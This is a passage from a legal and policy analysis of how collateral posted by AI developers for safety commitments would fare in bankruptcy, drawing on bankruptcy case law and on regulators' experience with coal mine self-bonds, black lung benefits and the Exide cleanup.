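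The developer should fund the full amount at once if it can. If it must pay in installments, the agreement should fix the dates and complete the payments quickly. Four payments of $500 million on the first day of each quarter in 2027 would finish on 1 October, and all would fall outside the 90-day period if the developer filed for bankruptcy after 30 December. The trust can also grow without new deposits, which the developer's creditors could challenge. If the fund earns 4 percent a year and the trustee keeps the income in it, $2 billion becomes about $2.25 billion in three years, before taxes and expenses.

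When the developer starts work on a new model, it can make a new promise and post separate collateral for it on the same day. The agreement should state that the new money secures only the new promise. If the new money also secures the old promise, creditors can call that part of it a preference.

Before closing, the developer should obtain a solvency opinion from an independent valuation firm. The opinion should apply all three financial tests as if the deposit had already left the company, and include a forecast in which revenue falls short and the next fundraising is late. The developer should pay the firm the same fee whatever it concludes, and update the opinion before each installment. A solvency opinion won't guarantee that the collateral survives, but it is much more persuasive than an analysis written after the bankruptcy.

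The developer's board should record why it is posting the collateral and what the company will receive. It should not describe the purpose as keeping money away from creditors. Section 548(e) lets the estate recover a transfer made within ten years before the bankruptcy filing to a "self-settled trust or similar device" if the debtor is a beneficiary and actually intended to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. A safety trust that refunds money to the developer might meet that description, so a careless email about the deposit could help the estate prove intent and recover the collateral.

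The developer must also check its loan agreements. Many prohibit the borrower from granting new liens or transferring large assets without permission. If a $2 billion deposit breaches that restriction, the lenders may be able to demand early repayment, which could bankrupt the developer. The developer should obtain the lenders' written consent before it signs the collateral agreement. A developer without debt could negotiate terms that permit safety collateral in its first large loan agreement, instead of asking for an exception later.

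The beneficiary should keep the opinion, the board's minutes, the consents and the bank's record of the transfer. Section 547(b) requires a trustee to consider a creditor's known or reasonably knowable defenses before suing over a preference, so sending the trustee these records early may prevent a lawsuit.

The parties should avoid collateral that the developer posts only once it is in distress. A developer might offer to deposit $2 billion if its cash ever falls below 12 months of spending. This costs nothing while the company is healthy, so its managers will probably prefer it. But because the deposit would secure a promise made years earlier, it could be reversed unless the developer stayed out of bankruptcy for more than 90 days after giving up much of its remaining cash. Its managers could also file for bankruptcy before making the deposit, leaving the institute with an unsecured claim.

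## Collecting after the developer has filed

A beneficiary whose collateral was funded early may be able to collect within days of the developer's bankruptcy filing. It must first find out who holds the money, because the automatic stay protects the developer and its estate but mostly doesn't apply to a third party's own money.

Suppose the developer filed this morning, the beneficiary is a testing institute, and the evaluator has already certified a breach.

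| Collateral | Who holds the money | The institute's first step |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of credit | The bank | Present the documents |
| Surety bond | The surety | Send the demand in the agreed form |
| Trust | An outside trustee | Deliver the evaluator's certificate |
| Pledged account | The developer, subject to the institute's lien | Ask the court for permission, and give the account bank no instructions until then |
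| Unfunded promise | Nobody | File a proof of claim |

The institute draws on the letter of credit first because it can expire, and the bank has to pay whatever happens to the developer. The trustee may hesitate to pay the institute from the fund, since the developer's right to a refund belongs to the estate and the payment would end that right. The institute can then ask the bankruptcy judge for a comfort order, a ruling that confirms the stay doesn't cover the fund. With $2 billion at stake, the order is worth waiting a few weeks for.

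The institute's lawyer should also enter an appearance in the case that day, so that the institute receives everyone's motions. Within a day or two of filing, the developer may ask for permission to spend pledged cash.

If the developer hasn't broken its promise yet, the institute has nothing to collect and should concentrate on keeping the collateral in force. The developer may try to reject the safety agreement under section 365, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019) that rejection breaches a contract without cancelling it. A bank or surety should therefore still have to pay if the developer later releases an untested model, as long as the bank's or surety's own promise is still in force.

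### What the stay forbids

Section 362(a) of the Bankruptcy Code, as printed in the U.S. Code, bars creditors from:

- suing the debtor, or continuing a lawsuit, over a claim that arose before the filing;
- enforcing an earlier judgment;
- taking or controlling property of the estate;
- creating, perfecting or enforcing a lien on that property;
- doing anything else to collect an old claim; and
- setting off a debt they owe the debtor against one it owes them.

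The institute therefore can't sue the developer for the forfeiture, freeze a pledged account or email the finance chief to demand payment. If it owes the developer $5 million for computing time, it can't simply deduct that from what the developer owes it.

The institute has a little more freedom with money it already holds. In *City of Chicago v. Fulton* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that merely keeping estate property after the filing does not violate the bar on controlling it. The developer can still sue to get the money back, so the institute should hold it in a separate account and ask the court what to do with it.

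Most courts treat an act that violates the stay as void, so a creditor that seizes an account will probably have to return the money and may also have to pay for the violation. Until 1984, courts could punish violators only for contempt, as Gould (2013) explains in *Don't Rely on Plain Meaning, Trust Your Intuition*. That year Congress added a right to damages, now section 362(k), for an "individual" injured by a willful violation. A corporate debtor generally can't use it, as a court held in the GYPC case summarized in ABI's *§ 362(k)*. But the Third Circuit, whose rulings bind Delaware's bankruptcy court, decided in 1990 that a corporation can count as an individual for this purpose. Felger and Fraser (2024) warn in *DE Bankruptcy Court Decision Provides Reminder of Potential Consequences* that a Delaware court may punish a violation severely even if the debtor lost nothing.

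### Asking for permission

A creditor with a lien can ask the court to lift the stay under section 362(d) on either of two main grounds. One is "cause", which includes a failure to protect the creditor's interest in the property. The other is that the debtor has no equity in the property and doesn't need it for an effective reorganization.

The second ground is unlikely to help with a pledged account. If the account holds $2 billion and the institute's enforceable loss is $200 million, the developer has $1.8 billion of equity in it. A company that files because it is short of cash will also have little trouble showing that it needs the money.

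The institute would therefore have to argue that its interest lacks protection, and the developer has the burden of proof on that point. The stay on the account ends automatically 30 days after the institute's request unless the court extends it. The court can also act without a hearing to prevent irreparable damage. In a large case the judge will probably extend the stay, but the deadline at least forces an early hearing.

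### Filing a proof of claim

If the institute can't collect everything from third parties and its own collateral, it should file a proof of claim for the unpaid debt, with the safety agreement and the evaluator's certificate attached. In chapter 11, the court sets the deadline. In a voluntary chapter 7 case, creditors generally have 70 days from the bankruptcy filing, and government agencies have 180. If the breach hasn't happened yet, the court can estimate the claim's value to avoid delaying the case.

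The institute may not have to subtract a third party's payment from its claim against the estate. In *Ivanhoe Building & Loan Association v. Orr* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court let a creditor claim the full amount it was owed, although it had already recovered part of it from property the debtor didn't own. The creditor could not collect more than the total debt. Suppose the institute has a valid $2 billion claim, collects $500 million from a surety, and the estate pays 20 cents on the dollar. Under this rule, the estate would pay the institute $400 million on the full $2 billion, instead of $300 million on the remaining $1.5 billion.

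A drawback of filing a proof of claim is that it generally lets the bankruptcy judge decide related disputes with the institute, such as a preference suit, without a jury. Under section 502(d), the court will also disallow the claim if the institute received an avoidable transfer and hasn't returned it.

### What a regulator can still do

The automatic stay restricts governments less. Under section 362(b)(4), a governmental unit can start or continue a case to enforce its police or regulatory power, and can enforce any resulting judgment except a money judgment. This police-power exception does not lift the bars on liens and setoff, so a regulator with a lien on the developer's account must ask permission to enforce it, as the institute would.

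The most influential reading of the exception is *Penn Terra Limited v. Department of Environmental Resources* (Garth, 1984). Penn Terra ran coal mines in Pennsylvania. The state had issued 36 citations, and the company had agreed to a repair schedule that it apparently didn't keep. In March 1982 it filed for chapter 7 with $660,000 of debts and $14,000 of property, including $13,500 it had deposited with the state as bonds. The state then got a court order requiring the company to repair the land. The bankruptcy court blocked the order, reasoning that it was an attempt to collect money because the company could obey only by spending money.

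The Third Circuit reversed. Garth wrote that a money judgment identifies who owes whom and fixes a definite sum, and that enforcing one typically means seizing the debtor's property to pay it. Pennsylvania's order did not fix a sum owed or seize property to pay one. The bankruptcy court can still enjoin a regulator's order under section 105 if it would do too much damage to the estate, but the trustee has to ask for the injunction and justify it.

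Garth thought courts should read the exception broadly, but its legislative history is less clear. According to a statement reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Automatic stay*, Congress intended "a narrow construction" that would let governments protect health and safety but not their financial interest in the debtor's property. Courts usually have to decide which of the two a regulator is mainly protecting.

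An order may also achieve little if the company can't afford to comply. Pennsylvania won the right to order a company to do the work, but the company had only $14,000, which was not enough to pay for it.

#### When an order becomes a debt

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), Ohio lost some of its power to enforce a cleanup order by taking over the cleanup itself. The state had ordered William Kovacs to clean up a hazardous waste site. When he didn't, it had a receiver take over the site and his assets. Kovacs then filed for personal bankruptcy. Ohio conceded that it now wanted only money from him, so the Court held that the cleanup order had become a debt, which bankruptcy could discharge. The Court added that Kovacs could still be prosecuted, and that anyone who possessed the site, including a buyer from the bankruptcy trustee, had to obey Ohio's environmental laws.

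Later courts differed on when a regulator's order counts as a claim for money. The Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement's *State Inquiry Report* (1991) describes two rulings. The Sixth Circuit treated an order to restore a mine as a money debt because the operator could not do the work himself and would have had to hire others. The Second Circuit held that an order to stop or reduce current pollution is not a claim, however the regulator words it.

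An AI regulator's safest order would forbid the developer to release a model, because the developer can obey without spending anything. An order to complete six months of testing is more vulnerable if the developer has dismissed its testers and would have to pay an outside firm. A regulator that had taken control of the model and was only billing the developer would be in much the same position as Ohio.

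#### Demands for a new bond

Courts have disagreed about whether a regulator can require a bankrupt company to replace collateral that has failed. Lodestar Energy held about 68 Kentucky mining permits, all bonded by Frontier Insurance. In August 2001, New York's insurance superintendent and Frontier asked a court to place the insurer in rehabilitation, and Kentucky suspended Frontier's authority to do business in the state. Kentucky gave Lodestar 90 days to find new bonds or stop mining. Lodestar was already in bankruptcy, and the bankruptcy court held that the stay barred the demand because the state was mainly protecting itself as a potential creditor.

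The district court reversed in *Bickford v. Lodestar Energy, Inc.* (Hood 2004), reasoning that a bond requirement gives a company an incentive to mine carefully because its conduct affects what a bond costs. In 2001, the Fourth Circuit had reached a similar conclusion about a hazardous waste landfill. The First Circuit had upheld civil penalties against a debtor in possession that failed to meet financial assurance rules during its bankruptcy. The weight of authority therefore favors the regulator.

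But the injunction against Kentucky lasted from November 2001 to January 2003, and the state didn't win its appeal until 2004. An AI developer could release several models in that time. A regulator should therefore demand replacement collateral as soon as a surety or bank looks weak, before the developer enters bankruptcy.

Calling in an existing bond can also fail. The Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement reports that West Virginia could order a bankrupt gas company to repair abandoned wells, but that the court voided the forfeiture of the company's performance bond because the state had acted after the filing. That result is hard to reconcile with the usual rule for money owed by an outside surety. It gives a public beneficiary good reason to seek a comfort order when the debtor's own money may back the bond.

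#### Fines

A regulator can usually establish the amount of a fine but can't collect it outside the bankruptcy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bankruptcy And The Government As Regulator* cites a labor case in which a federal agency could proceed until the court entered a money judgment, but then had to take that judgment to the bankruptcy court.

The stay may block some fines even earlier. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court (2024) for the Western District of Pennsylvania, Wyoming's oil and gas regulator sealed Black Diamond Energy's wells within hours of the company's filing because the company had ignored earlier orders, and sealed them again later after it kept operating them. ABI's *§ 362(b)(4)* reports that the court decided the stay applied to a fine for failing to meet reporting and payment obligations, because the fine was for a past wrong.

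The exception would only modestly help California enforce SB 53. The attorney general could probably keep suing a bankrupt developer for violating its safety framework, but to collect any fine, the state would have to file a claim like other creditors. The attorney general might also try to use the state's unfair competition law to get an order halting a release, but nobody has tested this. Canadian regulators would be in a stronger position.

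#### Private beneficiaries

The exception in section 362(b)(4) doesn't cover a private institute, even one that serves the public, because it applies only to governments and organizations that enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention. The institute can't rely on a regulator to collect its money, either. In a 2001 decision that Hood quotes, the Sixth Circuit held that a government lawsuit falls outside the exception if it mainly decides private rights, particularly if it would put certain private creditors ahead of others.

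The institute can still report a violation to the attorney general. Doing so might stop a release, and it would not be an attempt to collect a debt as long as the institute doesn't use the report to extract payment.

### Revoking a license for non-payment

*FCC v. NextWave Personal Communications* (2003) largely prevents a regulator from collecting a forfeiture by threatening to revoke the developer's license. NextWave had won 63 spectrum licenses at a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auction with bids of about $4.74 billion, payable in installments. It filed for chapter 11 in 1998 and stopped paying, and the FCC canceled the licenses.

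The U.S. Supreme Court held the cancellation unlawful. Section 525(a) of the Bankruptcy Code forbids a government to revoke a license solely because the debtor hasn't paid a dischargeable debt. The FCC said it had a regulatory motive for insisting on full and timely payment, but the Court held that the motive was irrelevant because the missed payment had triggered the cancellation.

NextWave has no direct bearing on model weights today, because no American law requires a license to hold them or to run a frontier model. If Congress or a state created such a license, a regulator could not tell a bankrupt developer to pay its $2 billion forfeiture or lose the license. The regulator would have a much better case for requiring every licensee to maintain collateral for future releases, and for halting releases by a developer whose letter of credit had expired. Hood cites a Sixth Circuit decision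 that drivers in bankruptcy still had to meet Ohio's financial responsibility rules. A statute should therefore make current collateral a condition of operating, separate from any duty to pay for past breaches.

### Abandoning model weights

Section 554 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee abandon property that burdens the estate or has little value. Quanta Resources, a waste oil processor, went bankrupt with more than 400,000 gallons of contaminated oil at a site in New Jersey and another 70,000 gallons in New York. The trustee couldn't sell the New York site and abandoned it. The guards left and the fire-suppression system was shut down, so New York had to clean up most of the site itself.

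In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that a trustee can't abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. In a footnote, the Court called the exception narrow and limited it to laws aimed at imminent and identifiable harm.

A trustee will rarely want to abandon a developer's best model, since it may be the estate's most valuable asset. The risk of abandonment is greater for a model that nobody will buy, perhaps because the developer withheld it after finding that it could help people build biological weapons. The estate would be paying to store and guard a model that earns no money. If it stopped paying, the weights might remain on a cloud company's servers with nobody monitoring who had access.

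A state has a plausible argument against this under Midlantic. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and a separate federal law, 28 U.S.C. § 959(b), requires trustees and debtors in possession to manage property according to state law. A trustee would answer that SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law and identifies no particular hazard, and that the theft of an unused model is a speculative harm. The state's argument would be much stronger with a specific statute and an evaluator's report on that model's dangers.

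Even if the state won, the trustee would only have to keep the weights or dispose of them safely. Unlike disposing of contaminated oil, disposing of weights may be cheap, since the trustee could delete every copy under the evaluator's supervision. Supervised deletion would also meet the refund condition suggested earlier for a developer that closes.

### How a lien loses ground

A beneficiary with only a lien has a harder time collecting than one with a trust or a letter of credit, because the court can change what the lien covers while the beneficiary waits.

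#### Cash collateral

Cash in a pledged account is "cash collateral" under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, so the developer must keep it separate and account for it until the institute or the court allows the developer to spend it. In return, the institute is entitled to "adequate protection", which under section 361 can be cash payments or a replacement lien.

Suppose a court accepts that the institute has a valid $2 billion claim secured by a $2 billion account. The developer spends $500 million a month and gets permission to use $750 million from the account over six weeks. In exchange, the institute receives a lien on chips appraised at $900 million. A slump then cuts the chips' sale value to $450 million. The institute's collateral is now $1.25 billion in cash and $450 million in chips, which is $300 million less than its claim.

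Section 507(b) would give the institute a high-priority claim for that shortfall. But section 364(c), in the U.S. Code (2018), lets the court rank a new lender ahead of even that claim. The institute should therefore ask for protection in cash or Treasury bills and object to an appraisal made before the slump.

If the enforceable claim is only $200 million, a sensible settlement would leave that sum in a blocked account and release the rest. The institute would give up money it was likely to lose anyway.

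#### Priming liens

A company in chapter 11 often needs a new loan, and the lender may demand a lien that ranks ahead of existing ones, called a priming lien. The court can approve one under section 364(d) only if the developer can't get credit any other way and the existing lienholder has adequate protection. According to Arnold & Porter's *Obtaining DIP Financing and Using Cash Collateral* (2004), courts did not often approve priming over the earlier lender's objection, but earlier lenders often agreed to it to attract new money. Pryor Cashman's *Courts Weigh Priming Liens Lender Protection* notes that courts still call the power to approve priming liens "extraordinary".

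The rule against penalties makes a safety lien unusually easy to prime. If a $2 billion account secures an enforceable claim of only $200 million, the developer can argue that the other $1.8 billion is a cushion. A lender could then take a senior lien for $1 billion, and the institute would still look fully protected. But the institute would lose that protection if the developer spent too much of the cash, so it should insist that the order bar the developer from drawing the account below $1.2 billion.

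A bank with an old lien can often avoid being primed by making the new loan itself, but a testing institute can't do this because it doesn't have $1 billion to lend.

#### Delay

Waiting costs money too. In *United Savings Association v. Timbers of Inwood Forest* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a secured creditor whose collateral is worth less than its claim isn't entitled to interest for the delay. If the institute has a $200 million claim and a lien on chips worth $150 million, it might wait two years to collect the $150 million. Even if the chips kept their value, that payment would be worth only about $139 million today at 4 percent interest. Chips usually lose value much faster than 4 percent a year.

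### Selling the weights

A failing developer may sell its whole business early in the case, including the weights. Courts have little experience with such sales. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (2026), by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, found few AI bankruptcies so far and left out companies that develop and provide their own models. Much of its analysis concerns businesses that depend on someone else's model, whose estates may own little more than a license.

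Section 363(f) allows a sale "free and clear" of other people's interests in the property if any of five conditions is met. Four of them are that the holder consents, that the interest is in genuine dispute, that the price is higher than the value of all the liens, and that a court could compel the holder to accept money instead.

An ordinary safety commitment probably won't bind a buyer of the weights, because only the developer made the promise. Courts have also read "interest" broadly enough to free buyers from many claims connected with the assets. The institute would keep whatever claim it had against the developer, but the buyer could release the model without the missing tests.

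The collateral may make this easier. A promise with a stated price looks like one that money can satisfy, which fits the fifth condition. It also looks like a "claim" under the definition in Kovacs, so a chapter 11 plan could discharge it. The parties can reduce this risk by stating that forfeiting the collateral doesn't release the developer from the commitment. In a mining case summarized by the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement, the court held that asking for a performance bond hadn't turned a cleanup duty into a money debt, partly because losing the bond wouldn't have ended the duty.

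A lien on the weights gives the institute more influence over the sale, but not control of what happens afterwards. In Clear Channel (2008), the Ninth Circuit's bankruptcy appellate panel held that, outside a chapter 11 plan, a senior lender could not use its debt to buy the property free of a junior lien if the junior lienholder objected. Courts elsewhere have been more willing to allow such sales. The institute must object before the sale closes, because under section 363(m) a successful appeal generally can't undo a completed sale to a good-faith buyer unless a court had put the sale on hold.

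A buyer must still obey laws that apply to its own conduct. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*, an article by two lawyers, says that a sale order may protect a buyer from copyright liability for how the developer trained the model, but not necessarily for the buyer's own use of it. The remark in *Kovacs* about later owners of the waste site supports applying the same reasoning to safety law.

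SB 53 might not cover an investment fund at all if the fund bought finished weights and trained nothing. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, and its framework requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

#### Using the refund to attract a careful buyer

The refund can give the estate a financial reason to preserve the commitment. Suppose a trust holds $2 billion and will return it only to a buyer that takes on the commitment and keeps it. One bidder offers $10 billion for the weights without the commitment. Another values them at $9.2 billion with the commitment and would pay an additional $1.1 billion, the value estimated earlier, for the chance of the refund, so it wins with a bid of $10.3 billion.

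If the trust held only $200 million, the refund would add about $110 million and the second bid would lose. A small fund can pay for tests, but it won't have much effect on who buys the model.

The developer could go further and put the weights' intellectual property in an independent trust, which would license it back on condition that users pass the safety tests. The estate would then own only the license. Chafetz and colleagues point out that bankruptcy doesn't enlarge a debtor's property rights and that many intellectual property licenses can't be transferred without the owner's consent. The trust could therefore block a careless buyer by refusing consent. But lenders and investors would strongly resist, because the developer would no longer own its main asset.

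#### What happened at 23andMe

A sale can come with conditions, as it did for the genetic testing company 23andMe. The company filed for chapter 11 in March 2025, when it held the data of about 15 million customers. The drugmaker Regeneron won the first auction with a $256 million bid. A nonprofit founded by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder, then won a final round with $305 million, and the judge approved the sale on 27 June.

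The buyer agreed to keep the existing privacy policies and customers' right to delete their data, and to set up a privacy advisory board. It also promised not to transfer the genetic data in a later bankruptcy unless the recipient accepted the same policies. More than two dozen states had challenged the sale, and most dropped their objections after the buyer made concessions.

Those objectors had legal support that a safety institute would lack. Under section 363(b)(1), if a company has told customers that it won't transfer their personal information, the trustee can't sell it contrary to that policy until an independent ombudsman has been appointed and the court has considered whether the sale would break other laws. The ombudsman reports to the judge on the sale but, as Spencer Fane notes, can't veto it. Several states also had genetic privacy laws. Nothing comparable requires a court to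 consider a developer's safety policy, although section 363(b)(1) might well apply to its users' chat logs.

The conditions also put fairly little burden on 23andMe's buyer, which wanted to keep running the service and needed customers to trust it. But a buyer of frontier weights might want them in order to release a model that the old owner had held back. That buyer would demand a large discount for having to wait, and creditors would object to the lower price.

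The institute should therefore get involved before bidding starts. It can ask the court to require bidders to state whether they will take on the commitment, and to let the developer consider their answers when choosing a winner. It should also tell state attorneys general and federal security officials who the bidders are, since these officials can raise objections that a private creditor can't. 23andMe took about 14 weeks from filing to approval of its sale, and a developer burning $500 million a month would probably have to move faster.

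### Keeping the weights secure and the staff paid

Even if an institute collects its $2 billion on the first day, the model is no safer. The developer still has the weights but may no longer have people to guard them. AI companies pay many of their employees partly in stock, which could be nearly worthless after a filing, and financially healthy competitors will try to hire them. If the security team leaves, an outsider might steal the weights before anyone schedules an auction.

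The developer needs the court's approval for most payments outside its ordinary business. It can ask on the first day of the case to pay overdue wages, and later to pay retention bonuses to safety and security staff. Section 503(c) severely restricts these bonuses for executives and other insiders but is less strict about ordinary employees. Judges usually listen to the argument that losing the security team could destroy the estate's most valuable asset.

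An institute with a lien can bargain for this. The developer wants the institute's consent to spend the pledged cash, and the institute can consent on condition that the budget covers the security team, storage for the weights and the evaluator's fees. An institute with a trust or a letter of credit has no such consent to trade, but it has money and could offer to pay those bills directly, or lend the estate enough to cover them, with the court's approval.

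The parties could also set up a separate $50 million fund in advance, held by the same trustee, to pay for guards, storage and a few engineers from the day the developer files, whether or not it has broken any promise. Because the money would pay outside contractors for work the estate needs, creditors would have little reason to object. The contractors would still need the developer's permission to enter its systems, so the developer should test that access once a year while it is solvent.

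## What regulators recovered when bonded companies failed

The best evidence of how safety collateral would perform comes from industries where regulators already require financial assurance. The nuclear trusts and the bonds for Fieldwood's offshore wells mostly worked, because someone other than the bankrupt company held the money or owed it. But coal regulators had often accepted only the company's own promise.

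### How coal companies qualified to self-bond

The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires coal companies to restore the land they mine and to post a bond for the cost. A company can buy a surety bond or post collateral such as cash or a letter of credit. Many states also accept a self-bond if the company passes financial tests.

According to *Self-Bonding Facts*, a page by the federal mining regulator, a company that wants to self-bond needs a tangible net worth of at least $10 million, at least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States, and either a credit rating of at least A or satisfactory financial ratios. *Now Is the Time to End Self-Bonding* (Cohn 2018), a report for a network of community groups that opposes the practice, gives the required ratios as total liabilities of no more than 2.5 times net worth and current assets of at least 1.2 times current liabilities.

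The first ratio depends heavily on the value of the company's assets. A company with $14 billion of assets and $10 billion of liabilities has a net worth of $4 billion and a ratio of 2.5, which just passes. If its assets lose a tenth of their value, its net worth falls to $2.6 billion and the ratio rises to about 3.8. But the company's accounts may not show the loss, because mines are rarely sold and, under accounting rules, companies don't usually adjust their stated value for a bad market. After its bankruptcy, Peabody Energy cut the stated value of its land and coal from $10.3 billion to $3.8 billion. An AI developer's models would be at least as hard to value.

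Peabody and Arch Coal also qualified through subsidiaries. Regulators tested the subsidiary that guaranteed the self-bond but didn't have to examine its parent. The subsidiaries, Peabody Investments Corp. and Arch Western Resources, had also guaranteed their parents' debts, so they filed for bankruptcy when their parents did. Their guarantees gave the states no protection from the parents' creditors.

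### Why regulators hesitated

Alpha Natural Resources filed for chapter 11 in August 2015 with about $655 million of self-bonds. Arch followed in January 2016 with $485.5 million, and Peabody in April with $1.1 billion to $1.2 billion. Bankrupt companies then had $2.4 billion of the country's $3.86 billion of self-bonds, according to Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy*.

Regulators could have acted earlier. When a company no longer qualifies for self-bonding, they can order it to replace its self-bonds, often within 90 days. But a surety will want cash from a struggling company, and raising that cash could bankrupt the company. Alpha cited such demands from Wyoming and West Virginia when it filed for bankruptcy.

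Officials disagreed about whether the companies could replace their bonds. Greg Conrad, who led an association of mining states, told the journalist Dylan Brown in early 2016 that he didn't think any company could replace all its bonds. Interior Secretary Sally Jewell said that sureties were "very happy to bond a number of these companies". An environmental campaigner blamed the delay on regulators' reliance on year-end accounts, which showed the industry's collapse too late.

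Bankruptcy strengthened the companies' bargaining position. The law forbids mining without adequate bonds, but enforcing it might have pushed the companies into liquidation and left the public to pay for the entire cleanup. So the states let them keep mining and accepted priority over other creditors for part of the money. West Virginia secured $39 million of the $244.4 million that Alpha had self-bonded there. Wyoming's deals covered less than 20 percent of Alpha's $411 million and Arch's $485 million in self-bonds.

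Those deals would have left large shortfalls in a liquidation. If Alpha had paid West Virginia's priority claim in full and its ordinary unsecured creditors 5 cents on the dollar, the state would have received about $49 million toward a $244.4 million obligation.

### What happened when the companies left bankruptcy

None of the three companies liquidated. Arch had argued that replacing its self-bonds would use up scarce cash, but it agreed to replace them all within 15 days of its bankruptcy plan taking effect, according to Insurance Journal's *Arch Coal Agrees to Fund Mine Cleanups to Exit Bankruptcy* (2016). Alpha agreed to replace its self-bonds in Wyoming but kept some for former mines in West Virginia. Peabody also replaced its self-bonds. In the four western states Cohn examined, self-bonds fell from about $2.6 billion in 2015 to $577 million in 2018.

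The replacements were mostly surety bonds. A financial adviser to Peabody said in March 2017 that sureties wanted less cash and lower premiums than the company's managers had expected. This partly supports Jewell's view, but the sureties were quoting for a company about to shed much of its debt and might not have offered the same terms two years earlier.

Sureties can also be too optimistic. Cloud Peak Energy, another Wyoming coal company, persuaded its sureties in 2017 to reduce their collateral from 15 percent of the bonds to 5.5 percent, then filed for bankruptcy in 2019. The risk of that misjudgment fell on the sureties, which had charged for taking it, whereas the state would have borne it if Cloud Peak had self-bonded.

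#### The industry's defense

The National Mining Association defended self-bonding in *Environmental Groups Fabricate a Problem to Justify an Agenda*. It noted that Congress had authorized the practice and let each state decide whether to accept it. It also said that self-bonded companies were still restoring land and that no coal company had tried to abandon its commitments "during or due to bankruptcy".

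The companies had self-bonded legally. The three largest survived because their mines were still worth operating, so the states never found out what the self-bonds would have paid in a liquidation.

The association also argued that refusing self-bonds from companies with a past bankruptcy would violate section 525 of the Bankruptcy Code, which limits discrimination against bankrupt debtors. This objection is reasonable against a rule that singles out former debtors, but much weaker against a financial test for all companies or a complete ban on self-bonding. *Bankruptcy's Role in the Growing Dilemma of Self-Bonding in the Coal Industry*, a law review article, proposes putting the ban on self-bonding by former debtors in the Bankruptcy Code itself, which would avoid the conflict.

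#### The rules in 2026

Congress did not end self-bonding after the bankruptcies. In August 2016 the federal mining regulator advised states to stop accepting self-bonds until the coal market improved, but it withdrew the advice in October 2017. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended a ban in 2018. It had found that coal was the only energy or mineral industry it reviewed in which regulators allowed self-bonding. According to an update to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), Congress had not passed a ban by February 2026, and GAO could find no current bill that included one.

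Federal supervision of the states has also narrowed. Under a rule that took effect on 23 March 2026, the federal regulator must give a state agency notice and a chance to correct an alleged violation, according to National Law Review's *OSM Finalizes Oversight Rules to Closely Resemble 2020 Version* (2026). The rule doesn't change the tests for self-bonding, but it gives the states more control over how strictly they enforce their coal programs.

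### Black lung benefits

The coal bankruptcies also left behind sick miners. Federal law makes mining companies pay benefits to miners totally disabled by black lung, a disease caused by breathing coal dust. If the responsible company doesn't pay, a federal trust fund does. A tax on coal finances the fund, but the fund has borrowed from the Treasury almost every year since 1979.

A company can buy insurance for black lung benefits or, with the Labor Department's permission, insure itself by posting collateral. Three self-insured companies that filed for bankruptcy between 2014 and 2016 had posted a total of $27.4 million in collateral. They left the fund owing an estimated $865 million in benefits to 3,322 people, according to GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2020).

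The department recovered very little more in bankruptcy. It received $7.4 million in a settlement with Alpha, which had left the fund with $494 million of liabilities. It also settled a general unsecured claim against James River Coal for about $400,000, after the company had left the fund with $141 million of liabilities. The department agreed to let Alpha insure itself again after the bankruptcy.

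Much of the blame lies with the department's earlier supervision. GAO found that the department had set the collateral without estimating future benefits and had not regularly checked whether the amount was still enough. The department also underestimated the damage. In June 2019, GAO reported that the three bankruptcies would cost the fund at most $325 million, but by January 2020 the department's estimate was $865 million. The department attributed the increase to more successful claims, rising medical costs, different interest-rate assumptions, and its failure to count Patriot Coal's future claims.

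Other companies' bankruptcies cost the fund nothing. Arch, Peabody and Walter Energy were self-insured too, but the reorganized company or a buyer took over responsibility for paying the benefits. Energy Future Holdings and Xinergy had commercial insurance. Federal law requires a black lung policy to state that the mining company's bankruptcy doesn't release the insurer, so the insurers still had to pay.

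#### A full-collateral rule and its possible repeal

In December 2024 the Labor Department issued a rule requiring self-insured coal companies to post security for 100 percent of their estimated liability. The department had reduced the requirement from 120 percent, according to its announcement, *US Department of Labor announces final rule adopting standards for coal mine operators*.

The Labor Department's black lung benefits rule may not have had much effect. Congressional Democrats said in late 2025 that the department was probably not enforcing it, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOL Ignoring Biden’s Black Lung Benefits Rule, Democrats Say* (2025). Two of those Democrats, Scott and Omar (2026), wrote to the department again in March to ask for meaningful answers.

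In July 2026 the Labor Department proposed replacing the rule. WorkCompCentral's *DOL Moves to Repeal 100% Security Requirement for Coal Operators* (2026) reports that the proposal would drop the 100 percent security requirement, and that before the requirement the department had treated a company's size as evidence that it could pay. Carter's *Advocates Urge Labor Department to Reject Rollback of Black Lung Self Insurance Protections* (2026) reports that on 28 September two Appalachian advocacy groups filed comments opposing the change.

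A safety agreement should require the full collateral at signing, so that it doesn't depend on a regulator's later discretion over the amount or on whether later officials enforce a rule. The Labor Department adopted a strict rule only after losing hundreds of millions of dollars, and within two years it proposed relaxing that rule.

### The Exide bankruptcy

Exide Technologies had posted real security for its battery recycling plant in Vernon, California, but not nearly enough. The plant, which stopped operating in 2015, had contaminated the site and thousands of nearby homes with lead. Exide filed its third chapter 11 case in May 2020, this time to liquidate.

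California held about $26.5 million of financial assurance for the plant, according to the Justice Department's *Fact Sheet for DOJ/EPA Public Meeting on October 13, 2020* (2020). The state had already set aside more than $270 million to clean the homes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court allows Exide to abandon a toxic site in Vernon* (2020). The two sums cover different work, but comparing them shows that the security could have paid for only a small part of the total harm.

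Exide sold its American business during the bankruptcy, but the proceeds went mainly to secured lenders and the costs of the case. Exide proposed putting 16 other contaminated properties into an environmental trust, which would receive about $24 million from bonds and $7.4 million from a group of creditors who held Exide's notes. In return, those creditors and others connected with Exide would be released from liability. The creditors weren't obliged to pay for the cleanup, so they probably offered the $7.4 million to get that release.

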